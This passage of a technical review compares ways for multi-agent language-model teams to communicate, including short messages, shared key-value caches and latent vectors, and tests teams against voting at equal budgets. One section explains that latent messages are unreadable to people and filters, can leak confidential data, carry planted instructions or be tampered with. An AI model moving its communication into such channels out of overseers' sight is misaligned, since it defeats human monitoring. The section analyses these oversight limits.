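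Language models can follow far more complicated rules than this recipient, so the theorem shows that the problem is possible, not that it is common. Xie and colleagues give the practical example of a message to a coding agent whose "action_type" field contains the word "edit". Another version might call the field "f1" and fill it with the code "A2". Both contain the same instruction, but the agent may not act on the second. When the researchers recoded messages on four benchmarks without changing their content, accuracy fell by 13.5 points on τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and by 6.0 on ContextBench, which tests finding relevant code in a software project. It fell by 3.5 points on ToolSandbox, which tests using tools in conversation, and did not change on BFCL, which tests calling functions correctly.

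In the main experiments, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote messages for a 9-billion-parameter one. The messages were at most 128 tokens long in ordinary form. The table shows how often the smaller model chose both the right object, such as a file, and the right action.

| Benchmark | No message | Full context | Short message |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextBench | 63.3% | 29.4% | 77.5% |
| ToolSandbox | 88.9% | 90.3% | 65.3% |
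| BFCL | 98.0% | 100% | 75.0% |
| τ-bench | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.9% |

On ContextBench, the full context was too much for the small model, and a short message helped it. On ToolSandbox and BFCL, the model already had what it needed, and the message misled it. These two tests have only 72 and 100 steps, but the losses of 17 and 23 steps are too large to attribute to chance.

The outcome depends on the pair of models as well as the task. When a 9-billion-parameter model wrote the messages, the recipient scored 91.7% on ToolSandbox but 56.5% on ContextBench, so the stronger sender was worse for one task and better for the other. GPT-4o-mini improved from 80.3% to 100% on ToolSandbox when it received messages from GPT-5.4. He et al., however, found that predictors did no better with summaries from a compressor of their own model family. Those summaries were prose and the predictors only had to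 answer a question, which probably makes a mismatch less likely than when the recipient must choose an exact action.

The 128-token limit may also have made messages less useful. On ContextBench, 404 of the 480 messages reached the limit. Messages improved accuracy by 10.6 points in those cases and by 32.9 points in the other 76, which needed less explanation and may also have been easier.

To separate the sender's mistakes from the recipient's, Xie and colleagues gave eight recipients identical messages, written by DeepSeek-V3.1, on ContextBench. DeepSeek-R1 took the right step in 73.1% of cases, GLM-5 in 38.2% and MiniMax-M2.5 in 3.6%. GLM-5 identified the right file about as often as DeepSeek-R1 did (74.1% versus 73.2%), but often chose to read the file when the expected action was to edit it. The scoring may overstate this problem, because reading a file before changing it is often sensible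 and the model may complete the repair one step later. Recipients responded very differently to the same messages, but the test did not measure how many tasks they would eventually have finished.

Since a message can help or harm, Xie and colleagues built a selector that estimates its value before each step and can send nothing, a short message or the full context. On 300 steps from ContextBench, the selector scored 73.7% with 1,735 tokens per step. Always sending a message scored 78.7% with 3,235 tokens, and never sending one scored 65.0% with 1,300. On τ-bench, the selector scored 8.3%, while always sending a rewritten message scored 13.9%. The selector did best on 36 steps from ToolSandbox, where it skipped the message without calling the sender. The recipient got all 36 steps right with 919 tokens per step, compared with 29 steps right and 3,085 tokens per step when it always got a message.

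## Passing internal states in place of text

However short a message is, the sender has to write it and the recipient has to read it. Writing takes longer because a model can process all the tokens of an input together, but it produces output one token at a time and runs its whole network for each. In *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026), three copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, read documents and wrote reports for a fourth copy. The three reports took a median of 73 seconds.

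Writing also discards information. Before a model picks a token, it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If it gives 55% to "Tuesday" and 40% to "Thursday" and picks "Tuesday", the recipient can't see how close the choice was. Liu estimates that one token carries at most 15 to 17 bits, while the internal state behind it can hold more than 40,000. The loss is smaller than these figures suggest, because a message has many tokens, the sender can write "Tuesday, or possibly Thursday", and most of what the internal state can hold may be of no use to the recipient.

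Latent communication removes the writing step by passing a model's internal numerical states to another model.

### Hidden states and the key-value cache

A language model first turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, called an embedding. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers (36 in Qwen3-8B). A layer's output for one token is called a hidden state. The model uses the last layer's hidden state for the latest token to calculate the probability of each possible next token.

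Inside each layer, a step called attention lets a token draw on the tokens before it. The layer computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. It gives each earlier token a weight by comparing its key with the current token's query, then adds up the earlier tokens' values in proportion to those weights. Providers store the keys and values for prompt caching, and this store is called the key-value cache.

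Agents could send each other either hidden states or keys and values. Shi, Chiesa and colleagues (2025), in *KVComm*, found two problems with hidden states. In the later layers, the latest token's hidden state holds most of what a model needs for its next token, so the recipient loses part of its own work if the system overwrites that state with the sender's or averages the two. Prepending the hidden states of all the sender's tokens to the recipient's helped only in the early layers, and then the recipient had to redo nearly all the processing. Keys and values avoid both problems. The recipient keeps its own hidden states, and its attention determines how much to take from the added material.

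### Passing on the whole cache

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system in which only the last agent writes text. In its simplest form, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver run in sequence on the same model.

The planner reads the question and its instructions, which fills its cache. It then feeds the last layer's hidden state back in as its next input, in place of a token embedding, and repeats this for a fixed number of latent steps, at most 80, without writing out a plan. Hidden states and embeddings have different statistical properties, so a matrix calculated once from the model's own weights converts each hidden state into an input embedding. The system then places the planner's entire cache in front of the critic's, layer by layer, and the critic continues as though it had read the planner's prompt and taken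 the latent steps itself. The refiner does the same, and the solver writes the answer. The method requires no training.

These are the results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compared with a chain that communicates in text. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, MedQA contains medical examination questions, and HumanEval+ is HumanEval with more tests.

| Benchmark | Accuracy: text | Accuracy: LatentMAS | Output tokens: text | Output tokens: LatentMAS | Seconds: text | Seconds: LatentMAS |
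|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 95.9% | 95.6% | 2,985 | 426 | 5,125 | 1,136 |
| GSM8K | 93.8% | 95.2% | 3,324 | 644 | 3,729 | 1,952 |
| MedQA | 80.3% | 80.7% | 3,444 | 1,841 | 4,142 | 1,420 |
| HumanEval+ | 81.1% | 86.5% | 5,934 | 2,042 | 4,062 | 1,285 |
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 66.7% | 32,092 | 10,593 | 4,554 | 1,149 |

Zou and colleagues report that, across nine benchmarks and several model sizes, the chain used 70.8% fewer output tokens than the text version, ran four times as fast and gained 2.8% in accuracy. The gain on AIME was one problem out of thirty.

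A latent step takes about as much computation as writing a token but does not appear in the token count. Counting these steps would add 240 for three agents taking 80 steps each, which still leaves the GSM8K total far below that of the text chain. This saving is measured against agents that write out their reasoning at length and pass all of it on. A text format such as PACT, which keeps the reasoning out of the shared history, would be a harder baseline.

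### Does the recipient use what is in the cache?

A gain in accuracy does not show that the solver learned anything from the other agents. To test whether it had, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, swapped caches between questions, so that the solver received a well-formed cache from the wrong one.

In one set of tests, only the sender had the necessary facts. It saw four made-up names, each paired with a made-up word, and the solver had to say which name went with a given word. With the right cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache from a list that did not contain the answer, it scored 23% to 25%, about the same as guessing. With a cache swapped in from another question, it scored 11%, and about 64% of its answers fit the other question's list. These results show that the solver used the contents of the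 cache, even when they were misleading.

On ordinary benchmarks, swapping the right cache for the wrong one made almost no difference. The same model scored 93.7% on GSM8K with either cache, and 75.2% on MedQA with the right cache against 74.8% with the wrong one. In all seven combinations of Qwen3 model and benchmark, the difference was reliably smaller than 2.8 points, a margin that Cheng and colleagues took from the gain reported for LatentMAS. The right cache was clearly better in only one combination, by 1.5 points.

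This agrees with Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's theorem that agents with the same evidence cannot inform each other. Each agent in a LatentMAS chain has the question in its own prompt, so the cache contains no facts that the solver lacks. The solver is also told to ignore latent information that does not help. The benchmark gains are therefore weak evidence that the agents pass on useful thoughts.

However, the audit does not show that the earlier agents were useless. When Cheng and colleagues replaced the cache with zeros on MedQA, accuracy fell by 14.7 points. Having a well-formed cache may help the solver whatever its content, or the zeros may have disrupted the solver. Removing the cache would have been a better test of what the solver could do alone.

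### How many bytes a cache takes

A latent message contains no text tokens, so a token count makes it look almost free. Its size in bytes is very different. In each of its 36 layers, Qwen3-8B stores a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each for every token, and each number takes two bytes:

$$36 \times 2 \times 1{,}024 \times 2 = 147{,}456 \text{ bytes per token}.$$

This matches the 144 kibibytes per token that Rossi and colleagues give. A message of 300 tokens is about 1,200 bytes as English text, at four characters per token. The cache for those tokens is 44 million bytes, about 37,000 times as large. LatentMAS also sends the cache of the sender's prompt, which can be far longer than the message. The table compares two links that Rossi and colleagues consider, a Wi-Fi connection at 300 megabits per second and a direct connection between graphics processors at 450 gigabytes per second.

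| What the sender transmits | Size | Wi-Fi | Direct connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 tokens as text | 1.2 KB | 0.03 ms | Negligible |
| Cache of 300 tokens, 11 of 36 layers | 13.5 MB | 0.4 s | 0.03 ms |
| Cache of 300 tokens, all layers | 44 MB | 1.2 s | 0.1 ms |
| The same with a 5,000-token prompt | 782 MB | 21 s | 1.7 ms |

If the sender writes 50 tokens per second, the text message takes six seconds to write. Sending the cache between processors in one machine takes negligible time by comparison. Sending the cache of the whole prompt over Wi-Fi takes more than three times as long as writing the message.

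The recipient also has to hold the cache in memory, and every token in it takes up a place in the context window, just as if the recipient had read the text. This undoes the main benefit of dividing a long input among several agents. Rossi and colleagues had three agents read at least 40,000 tokens each and send their full caches to a fourth. The combined cache had at least 120,000 positions, or nearly 18 gigabytes. On all 50 questions, it left the recipient too little room to write an answer.

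### Sending only some of the layers

Shi and colleagues propose KVComm, which sends the keys and values of selected layers. The sender reads a document without the question and generates no text. The recipient, which has the question, adds the sender's keys and values to its own in the matching layers.

The system chooses layers using a score that combines two numbers. The first is the amount of attention from the question's tokens to the document in that layer, measured on sample questions. The second is highest at a chosen layer near the middle of the stack and falls off on either side, on the theory that middle layers hold the most transferable meaning. The system uses the highest-scoring layers for all later questions, and a single sample question was enough to choose them.

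Shi and colleagues tested KVComm with nine pairs of models on eight datasets. They report that, with as few as 30% of the layers, it performs comparably to a single model that reads both the document and the question, which they treat as an upper bound. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for two fine-tuned versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Countries and Tipsheets are small artificial datasets. MuSiQue, like HotpotQA, requires combining several facts.

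| Dataset | No message | Text debate | 30% of layers | 50% | 70% | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 5 | 43 | 46 | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| Tipsheets | 32 | 72 | 45 | 81 | 81 | 91 |
| HotpotQA | 23 | 43 | 46 | 57 | 65 | 73 |
| MuSiQue | 2 | 18 | 28 | 32 | 36 | 51 |

Sending 30% of the layers mostly gives scores well below the upper bound. On HotpotQA, it closes less than half of the gap between no message and the upper bound, while sending 70% closes 84%. A pair of 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models scored 2 on HotpotQA with 30% of the layers, lower than the 13 they scored with no message. Sending 30% is therefore enough only in the best case, and developers should expect to send half the layers or more.

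The text debate did badly partly because the sender had to write about a document without knowing what the recipient would need. One-way messages failed in Chu and Shen's manual task for the same reason. In KVComm, the recipient's attention selects the relevant passages instead. KVComm also took 2.5 to 6 times less computation than the upper bound, because the recipient's attention covers the document only in the selected layers.

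The audit by Cheng and colleagues tested a version of KVComm that sent the cache from 11 of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers. On the test with private names and words, the recipient got 32% right with the correct cache and 23% with a swapped one, compared with 100% for LatentMAS, which sends the full cache. The partial cache therefore carried some of the content, but too little to be of much use.

### Sending only some of the positions

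Li, An and Du (2026), in *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay*, shorten the cache by forwarding fewer positions. In a LatentMAS chain, each agent forwards its own cache along with everything it received, so the message grows with each agent. Their method forwards all the latent steps but only 32 positions from each agent's prompt, the ones the latent steps attended to most. This keeps 9.9% to 20.2% of the prompt's cache, depending on the benchmark.

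The method then restores part of what it dropped by adding a correction to the values it kept. Suppose each value is just two numbers, and the system kept a token with the value (1, 0) and dropped one with the value (3, 4). The dropped value is the sum of (3, 0), which points in the same direction as the kept value, and (0, 4), which is perpendicular to it. Attention that would have gone to the dropped token now shifts to the kept one, so adding (3, 0) would count that part twice. Only (0, 4) is missing. If the dropped token received a quarter as much attention as the kept one, the system adds a quarter of the missing part, (0, 1), and the kept value becomes (1, 1). With many dropped tokens, the system averages their missing parts, weighted by attention, and keeps only the few strongest directions.

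The results below are for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using the version of the method that chooses positions separately for each part of the attention mechanism. MBPP+ is a set of short Python tasks.

| Benchmark | Full cache | Shortened | Shortened, with correction | None of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.0% | 86.8% | 87.5% | 82.2% |
| MedQA | 61.7% | 59.0% | 61.4% | 57.2% |
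| GPQA | 39.3% | 33.3% | 34.0% | 29.8% |
| HumanEval+ | 68.9% | 62.4% | 68.3% | 64.6% |
| MBPP+ | 58.2% | 59.1% | 59.7% | 61.7% |

On average, shortening the cache lowered this model's score by 2.7 points, and the correction recovered about half of that. With models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, the loss was under one point and the correction made little difference. Li and colleagues suggest that on programming tasks the prompt acts as a scratchpad, and dropping most of it removes distractions. But dropping prompt positions is a mild test of compression in this chain, because every agent still has the question in its own prompt.

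Shortening the cache reduced it from 290 megabytes per agent to 61, but a run of the chain took 26.0 seconds instead of 24.7, because calculating the correction took 1.3 seconds and the solver wrote 8% more tokens. All the agents ran in one process on one machine, so transferring the full cache took no time. Over a network, three agents each sending 229 megabytes less would save at least 1.3 seconds if the link between them carried less than about four gigabits per second. Most connections inside a data centre are faster than that, so the main benefit there would be the 8% saving in memory.

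Rossi and colleagues apply the same idea to senders that hold long documents the recipient has never seen, where it can help more. After each sender has read its documents, their method, CacheBack, gives it the recipient's question and checks which positions the words of the question attend to. It gives extra weight to positions that receive strong attention from only a few of those words, because a simple average would overlook a passage that answers just one part of the question.

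CacheBack was tested on FanOutQA, where a typical question asks for the highest elevation in each of the five largest US states. The text agents also saw the question and wrote reports on their documents. With Qwen3-8B, messages that kept a quarter of the positions led to 55.3% correct answers, compared with 40.7% for text reports, a difference of about seven of the 50 questions. The median time to an answer fell from 612 to 192 seconds when all 50 questions arrived at once. Across four families of models, the accuracy gain over text was between 7.3 and 20.7 points. At one-eighth of the original length, CacheBack kept 93% of the relevant evidence, while the best method that chose positions without using the question kept 68%.

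CacheBack replaces the keys and values at each chosen position with a single vector 18 times smaller, from which the recipient recomputes them. For positions that come from a document, the sender can transmit just the token's number in the vocabulary, which cut the size by a further factor of 75 and the transfer time over Wi-Fi from 664 milliseconds to 9. A list of token numbers is ordinary text, so much of the gain probably comes from quoting passages exactly without having to write them out, and less from passing on internal states.

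### Mixing latent vectors with text

LatentMAS and KVComm send state in one direction along a fixed route, in a form people cannot read. *HyLaT* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits each message into six latent vectors that replace the explanation and a short text that gives the answer. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model in the main experiments, the six vectors take up about 25 kilobytes, far less than a key-value cache.

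Unlike LatentMAS, HyLaT requires training, in two stages. In the first, the model learns from questions that come with a written explanation and a short answer. It processes each question twice, once with the written explanation and once with six vectors it generates in place of the explanation. Training moves the model's internal state just before the answer in the second pass closer to its state at the same point in the first. In the second stage, pairs of agents discuss questions over two rounds and learn to interpret each other's vectors. Without the second stage, 22% of the outputs had the wrong format and average accuracy fell from 57.8% to 43.6%.

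Mou and colleagues tested three agents debating for two rounds on eight sets of questions, five of them from datasets used in training.

| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, untrained | 46.2% | 114 | 1.25 |
| Text debate, untrained | 49.5% | 1,248 | 13.15 |
| Text debate, same training data | 58.4% | 505 | 5.47 |
| Only vectors until the last round, same training data | 56.2% | 57 | 0.70 |
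| HyLaT | 57.8% | 72 | 1.47 |

HyLaT generates 94% fewer tokens than the untrained debate and scores eight points higher. The accuracy gain comes from the training, since a text debate with the same training scores 0.6 points higher than HyLaT. HyLaT generates 86% fewer tokens than that trained debate, which is still a good tradeoff for the slightly lower score. Each message averages only twelve tokens, so the count probably includes the vectors.

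Agents trained this way could also join a debate with text-only agents, which would read the short answers and ignore the vectors. Accuracy held up when the researchers added moderate random noise to the vectors. They attribute this to the text answers, but it could also mean that the recipients make little use of the vectors. Replacing the vectors with ones from another question, as Cheng and colleagues did with caches, would help to show whether the recipients use them.

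### Matching models

A model can use another model's cache only if the two have the same number of layers and the same vector sizes, and were trained to use the cached values in the same way. KVComm requires both models to be copies or fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Developers also need access to the internals of both models, which in practice limits them to models with public weights. Even matching models may fail to share a cache. Cheng and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model could not use the caches it received in either configuration released with LatentMAS.

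One way to pass internal states between different models is to train a small network that translates them. Cache-to-Cache does this for whole caches. When Cheng and colleagues tested its released translator from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B with private facts, the recipient scored 23% with either the right cache or a swapped one. It answered nearly every question when the same facts were in its prompt as text. They tested only one released configuration, and the result does not rule out gains on other tasks. HyLaT had more success with a translator for its six vectors, which let a Llama model and a Qwen model debate each other, though the mixed pair sometimes did worse than two copies of the stronger model. A team that uses several kinds of model can also send caches only between agents that run the same model and use text between the rest.

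### Messages that people cannot read or filter

A developer can read a text-based team's transcript to find out why it failed, but a cache is a block of numbers that can't be read in the same way. LatentMAS has a debugging mode that converts latent steps into readable text, but generating that text takes time and may leave out information that the numbers held. HyLaT keeps each agent's answer readable in every round, but the reasoning behind it stays hidden, and Mou and colleagues regard decoding the vectors as an open problem. Liu recommends text where people have to oversee the work or the agents belong to different organisations, and latent messages for intermediate steps between closely linked agents.

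Software also has difficulty inspecting a cache, since a filter cannot search it for passwords, personal data or planted instructions the way it can search a text message before delivery. A full cache also includes states from everything the sender read, so an agent that has seen a confidential file may pass on its contents without choosing to. Sending only the positions relevant to the recipient's question reduces what gets through, but this selection does not check whether the contents are confidential.

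Someone could also alter a cache on its way to the recipient, and Cheng and colleagues' test with swapped caches showed that a recipient will readily act on wrong content. *KVMARK* (2026) proposes a fragile watermark, a hidden mark that breaks if anyone changes the cache in transit. The mark can reveal tampering, but it can't detect a cache that was already wrong or harmful when the sender produced it.

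## Whether a cheaper team beats one model with the same budget

Researchers measured most of the savings described so far against a version of the same team that was larger or exchanged more messages. A developer who has no team yet needs to compare the reduced team with one model given the same budget. In the AgentDropout tests, the pruned Llama 3 team scored three points higher than one model reasoning step by step. But the team used as many tokens as 23 such answers, and a vote among 23 answers might have scored higher.

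### Samples, thinking and communication

A developer with extra tokens can sample more answers from one model, let one model reason for longer, or have several agents read each other's work. A debate does all three. Five agents in a three-round debate produce five opening answers, write three times as much as agents that answer once, and exchange messages. If the debate beats a single quick answer, any of these could be the reason.

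Sampling one model several times and taking a majority vote can change its accuracy substantially. If a model picks the right one of two possible answers 60% of the time, a majority of five independent answers is right 68% of the time. Voting makes a weak model worse, because if the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time. Voting also helps less when the answers share mistakes. If the correlation between any two answers is ρ, an average over K answers is only as reliable as one over K/(1 + (K−1)ρ) independent answers, so five answers with a correlation of 0.5 are as reliable as 1.7 independent ones. Agents that have read each other's answers are likely to share mistakes, which weakens a vote at the end of a debate.

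Sajjadi Mohammadabadi splits a team's gain over a single answer into three parts:

$$p_{\text{team}}-p_1=\underbrace{[v(K)-p_1]}_{\text{one sample per agent}}+\underbrace{[v(k)-v(K)]}_{\text{samples for the remaining tokens}}+\underbrace{[p_{\text{team}}-v(k)]}_{\text{communication}}$$

Suppose one answer is right 60% of the time, a vote over five independent answers is right 66% of the time, and a vote over 22 is right 68% of the time. A five-agent debate that uses as many tokens as the 22 answers is right 67% of the time. The debate is seven points more accurate than one answer, but sampling accounts for a gain of eight points and communication for a loss of one. A single model could also use the extra tokens to reason for longer. If that works better than voting, comparing the team only with a vote overstates how well it does against one model.

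A comparison supports crediting a team with a gain only if the team beat a baseline that used at least as much of the matched resource. If the baseline used no more than the team and did at least as well, the comparison rules out a gain. A team's win over a baseline that used less is inconclusive. The matched resource can be thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent samples or tool calls. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends naming it before looking at the results, because a baseline can use as much of one resource as the team but less of another.

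### Published gains against a stronger baseline

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied these rules to nine published studies with 516 team configurations. Five of the studies tested their teams against both a single pass and a sampled baseline, which gave 318 paired comparisons. The team beat the single pass in 123 of them, but 53 of those advantages disappeared against the sampled baseline. Only 15 of the 53 advantages over the single pass had been larger than chance could easily produce.

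Teams were 4.2 percentage points less accurate on average than sampled or budget-matched baselines, and did no better than them in 74% of comparisons. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, and one study supplied 180 of the 516 configurations, so the average describes these studies rather than multi-agent systems in general. The teams also scored 3.2 points lower on average than a single pass, which suggests that many were poor teams by any standard. The average loss was only 1.2 points in the two studies that enforced a shared budget, one of which was the scaling study by Kim and colleagues.

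Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ran one of the clearest of these comparisons in *Debate or Vote*. Five copies of a model answered questions from seven benchmarks and then debated. The researchers also took a vote among the five initial answers.

| Model | One answer | Debate, 2 rounds | Debate, 5 rounds | Vote on opening answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 70.5% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.3% | 67.6% | 72.4% |
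| Average | 67.0% | 71.5% | 69.1% | 74.7% |

The two-round debate scored 4.5 points higher than a single answer but 3.1 points lower than the vote. The vote used fewer tokens, because the debate starts by producing the same opening answers. The vote did at least as well in eight of the fourteen combinations of model and benchmark, which rules out a gain from debating in those cases. The debate scored higher in the other six, but it also used more tokens, so the test is inconclusive for them.

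Nearly all of the 3.1-point gap comes from the two arithmetic benchmarks. On the simpler one, the Qwen model got 81% right alone, 76% after two rounds of debate and 99% with a vote. On the other five benchmarks, the vote matched the debate's average accuracy with less computation.

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which each agent keeps a running count for each possible answer and adds one whenever a colleague gives that answer. If all agents start out 60% confident in the right answer, then on average 60% of the messages they receive support it. Their average confidence therefore stays at 60%, though it drifts up or down in individual debates. A vote does better because the most common answer is more likely to be right than any one agent's answer. The model assumes that agents count answers without judging the arguments for them, and the researchers improved their debates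 by changing this so that correct answers had more influence than wrong ones.

### Debate and voting at equal token use

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a test that measured token use, with five copies of Llama 3.1 8B answering 250 MMLU-Pro questions. A three-round debate got 56.7% right with 19,571 tokens per question, while a vote over 16 independent answers got 58.1% right with 13,982. Voting's estimated lead of 1.5 points has a confidence interval from 6.5 points in favour of voting to 3.5 points in favour of debate, so debate could still be slightly better. Mixture-of-agents, in which models read a set of earlier answers and write improved ones, scored 7.2 points lower than voting at the same token use, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

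Taking a vote right after the opening answers would have saved 78.4% of the debate's tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, with an interval from a 5.1-point loss to a 3.4-point gain. Several of the pruning and compression methods in earlier sections saved less and needed training or a second model.

The debate also made mistakes harder to notice. All five agents gave the same wrong answer on 16.4% of questions after the debate, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. A developer who checks answers only when agents disagree would miss many more errors after a debate. In another version, the software replaced each message with text of about the same length from a different question. These agents still got 55.0% right, so the content of the real messages added at most 1.7 percentage points in this sample.

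Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also compared debate with voting on Hidden Profile, the earlier test in which five agents with partial evidence chose among four candidates and did worse than guessing:

| Method | Correct | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Vote over 5 partial views | 7.7% | 3,965 |
| Vote over 30 partial views | 1.0% | 23,002 |
| Debate among 5 partial views | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Debate with messages from other questions | 24.8% | 34,819 |
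| Random choice among four | 25.0% | 0 |
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |

More votes made the results worse because an agent with a partial view usually prefers the wrong candidate, and a larger vote makes that candidate more likely to win. The debate scored 17 points higher than a vote that used nearly the same number of tokens, but lower than a debate with irrelevant messages. Beating an equal-budget baseline is therefore weak evidence for a team if a developer could have given one agent all the evidence. These results come from a single small model without a thinking mode, and stronger models may share and combine evidence much better.

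### Equal thinking tokens

One model can also use the extra tokens to reason for longer. Tran and Kiela gave single agents and teams the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses for intermediate reasoning, excluding prompts and final answers. They tested four models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families on FRAMES and the four-step questions in MuSiQue, which both require combining several facts. The chain in the table has a planner, a series of workers and an agent that combines their results. The role team has two solvers, a fact finder and a sceptic. The figures are averages over all models and both benchmarks.

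| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Chain | Debate | Role team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 36.3% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 36.5% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 38.1% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 39.8% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 41.7% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.3% |

The single agent's lead was largest at 1,000 tokens. By 10,000, its lead over the debate and the role team could easily have been due to chance, and only the chain was still clearly behind. At 100 tokens, the teams were about seven points ahead, probably because messages between agents don't count toward the thinking budget, so an agent with almost no room to think can reason in its messages instead.

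The single agent and the teams had the same token limits but did not use the same number of tokens. With a limit of 1,000, on questions that both got right, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 217 tokens of visible reasoning as a single agent and 483 as a chain. Tran and Kiela therefore tested a single agent with instructions to consider several readings of the question first, which mostly helped the Gemini models. The limit also doesn't count the messages that team members read, so the single agent matched the teams while using fewer tokens overall. These results rule out an advantage for these teams on these questions, at least above the smallest limit.

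On 1,175 MuSiQue questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent and the chain were both right 265 times, only the single agent was right 124 times, and only the chain was right 72 times. The chain considered about twice as many people, places and things, which sometimes turned up an answer that the single agent missed, but it also drifted away from the question. In 23 of the 124 cases the chain got wrong and the single agent got right, the correct answer appeared in the chain's reasoning but was lost before the end.

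The single agent was still ahead when 30% of the input tokens were replaced with random ones, but the chain was clearly better when 70% were replaced. Deleting tokens or adding irrelevant sentences did not give the chain an advantage, so the chain seems to help more with misleading input than with long or incomplete input.

### Where teams win at equal budgets

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, found that teams had an advantage even when every agent got the same question. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions and estimated the computing time of 34 configurations, which ranged up to about twenty times that of a single answer. A single answer was correct 64.3% of the time, compared with 68.7% for the best voting configuration, 70.0% for the best debate and 71.4% for the best mixture-of-agents. Voting stopped improving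 at about ten answers, while mixture-of-agents kept improving up to the largest size tested, four layers of five models each.

The opposite result for mixture-of-agents in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test may be due to the model, since one with 70 billion parameters is probably better at merging five answers than one with 8 billion. The margin is also small, at 2.7 points, or 27 of 1,000 questions, and the researchers compared each method's best configuration on the same questions they used to pick it. Methods with two settings to vary, such as the numbers of models and layers, have more chances of a lucky best score than voting, which has only one setting.

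The case for teams is stronger when the material doesn't fit into one context. *OrchBench* (2026) simulated plans in which one or several agents work through a list of subtasks. With a context limit of 16,000 tokens, the teams' average quality was 0.302 higher than the single agent's, because the single agent had to compress its notes repeatedly. With a limit of 128,000 tokens, the difference was 0.007, and the team was worse in 82% of the pairings of model and problem. Teams still did better only on the problems with 100 subtasks.

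However, a single agent can also avoid a long context. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) argues that when a task splits into independent branches, the gain comes from starting each branch with a fresh context, and a single agent can do that by clearing its history between branches. In the earlier example of a forty-step job, one agent that cleared its history every ten steps would read no more history than the four agents who split the job. The team can still finish sooner because its members can work at the same time.

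*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared a team led by a Claude Haiku 4.5 coordinator, which creates helpers and gives them tasks, with a single Haiku agent that kept revising its work until it had spent as much money as the team. The team won on three of four tasks: answering questions about document sets of more than 200,000 tokens, writing long surveys and collecting facts from the web. On the surveys, it scored 40.5, compared with 31.3 for the single agent at equal cost and 26.2 for a single agent without the extra budget. But the coordinator could choose helpers from six different models, so part of the gain may come from mixing models. Repeated revision is also a weak way to use a budget, and in tests by Wunderlich and colleagues it did worse than a single answer.

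*AgentRadio* (Ren, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain at a nearly equal budget. The researchers compared a single Claude Code agent with teams of four on 124 questions about how large software projects behave, which an agent can answer only by building and running the software. An answer is correct only if it contains every fact on a list, which has twelve facts on average. In the full system, messages arrive in the background while an agent works, so one agent's discovery can change what another is doing.

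| System, with Claude Opus 4.6 | Questions solved | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 32.3% | $2.96 |
| Best of six single-agent runs | 37.9% | $17.76 |
| Four agents, work divided, no discussion | 39.5% | $5.38 |
| Four agents that agree on a plan and review the results | 51.6% | $15.59 |
| The same, with messages arriving during the work | 62.1% | $19.45 |

The single-agent baseline cost 9% less than the full team, which is too little to explain a 24-point gap. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the baseline cost slightly more than the team ($2.52 against $2.46) and solved 31.4% of the questions, while the team solved 50.8%, so that comparison meets the rule for crediting a gain. Communication took up most of the team's budget, but it was worth the expense. The cheapest team, which did not discuss the work, solved far fewer questions than either team that did.

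The baseline used its budget poorly, though. Ren and colleagues ran the whole benchmark six times and kept the run with the highest total, so questions answered correctly only in other runs did not count. For a task like this, a better baseline would have one more agent read all six answers and merge them. The single agent got 84.2% of the individual facts right, compared with 93.1% for the full team, and it often failed because it missed one or two. Merging six answers might have supplied many of the missing facts. Having an agent read several answers counts as communication under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's definition, but it is the simplest form, and a more elaborate system should have to beat it. Developers should also compare a team with a single agent using a better model, since one using the newer Opus 4.8 solved 57.2% of the questions.

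### How prices and waiting time change the ranking

Two methods that use the same number of tokens can cost very different amounts. In an analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Bai and colleagues distinguish four kinds of token with separate prices: fresh input, input written to the provider's cache, input read from the cache, and output. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) lists the model's January 2026 prices for these as $3.00, $3.75, $0.30 and $15.00 per million tokens, respectively.

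Suppose the task is to answer a question about a 20,000-token report. One agent could read it once and write 20,000 tokens of reasoning. Four agents could instead debate, with each reading the report and writing a 1,000-token answer, then rereading the report along with the other three answers and writing another. The debate uses 180,000 tokens. A vote among nine independent 1,000-token answers uses about as many, 189,000, so it is a fair comparison. The table assumes that a model writes 50 tokens per second, that agents work in parallel where possible, and that reading takes no time.

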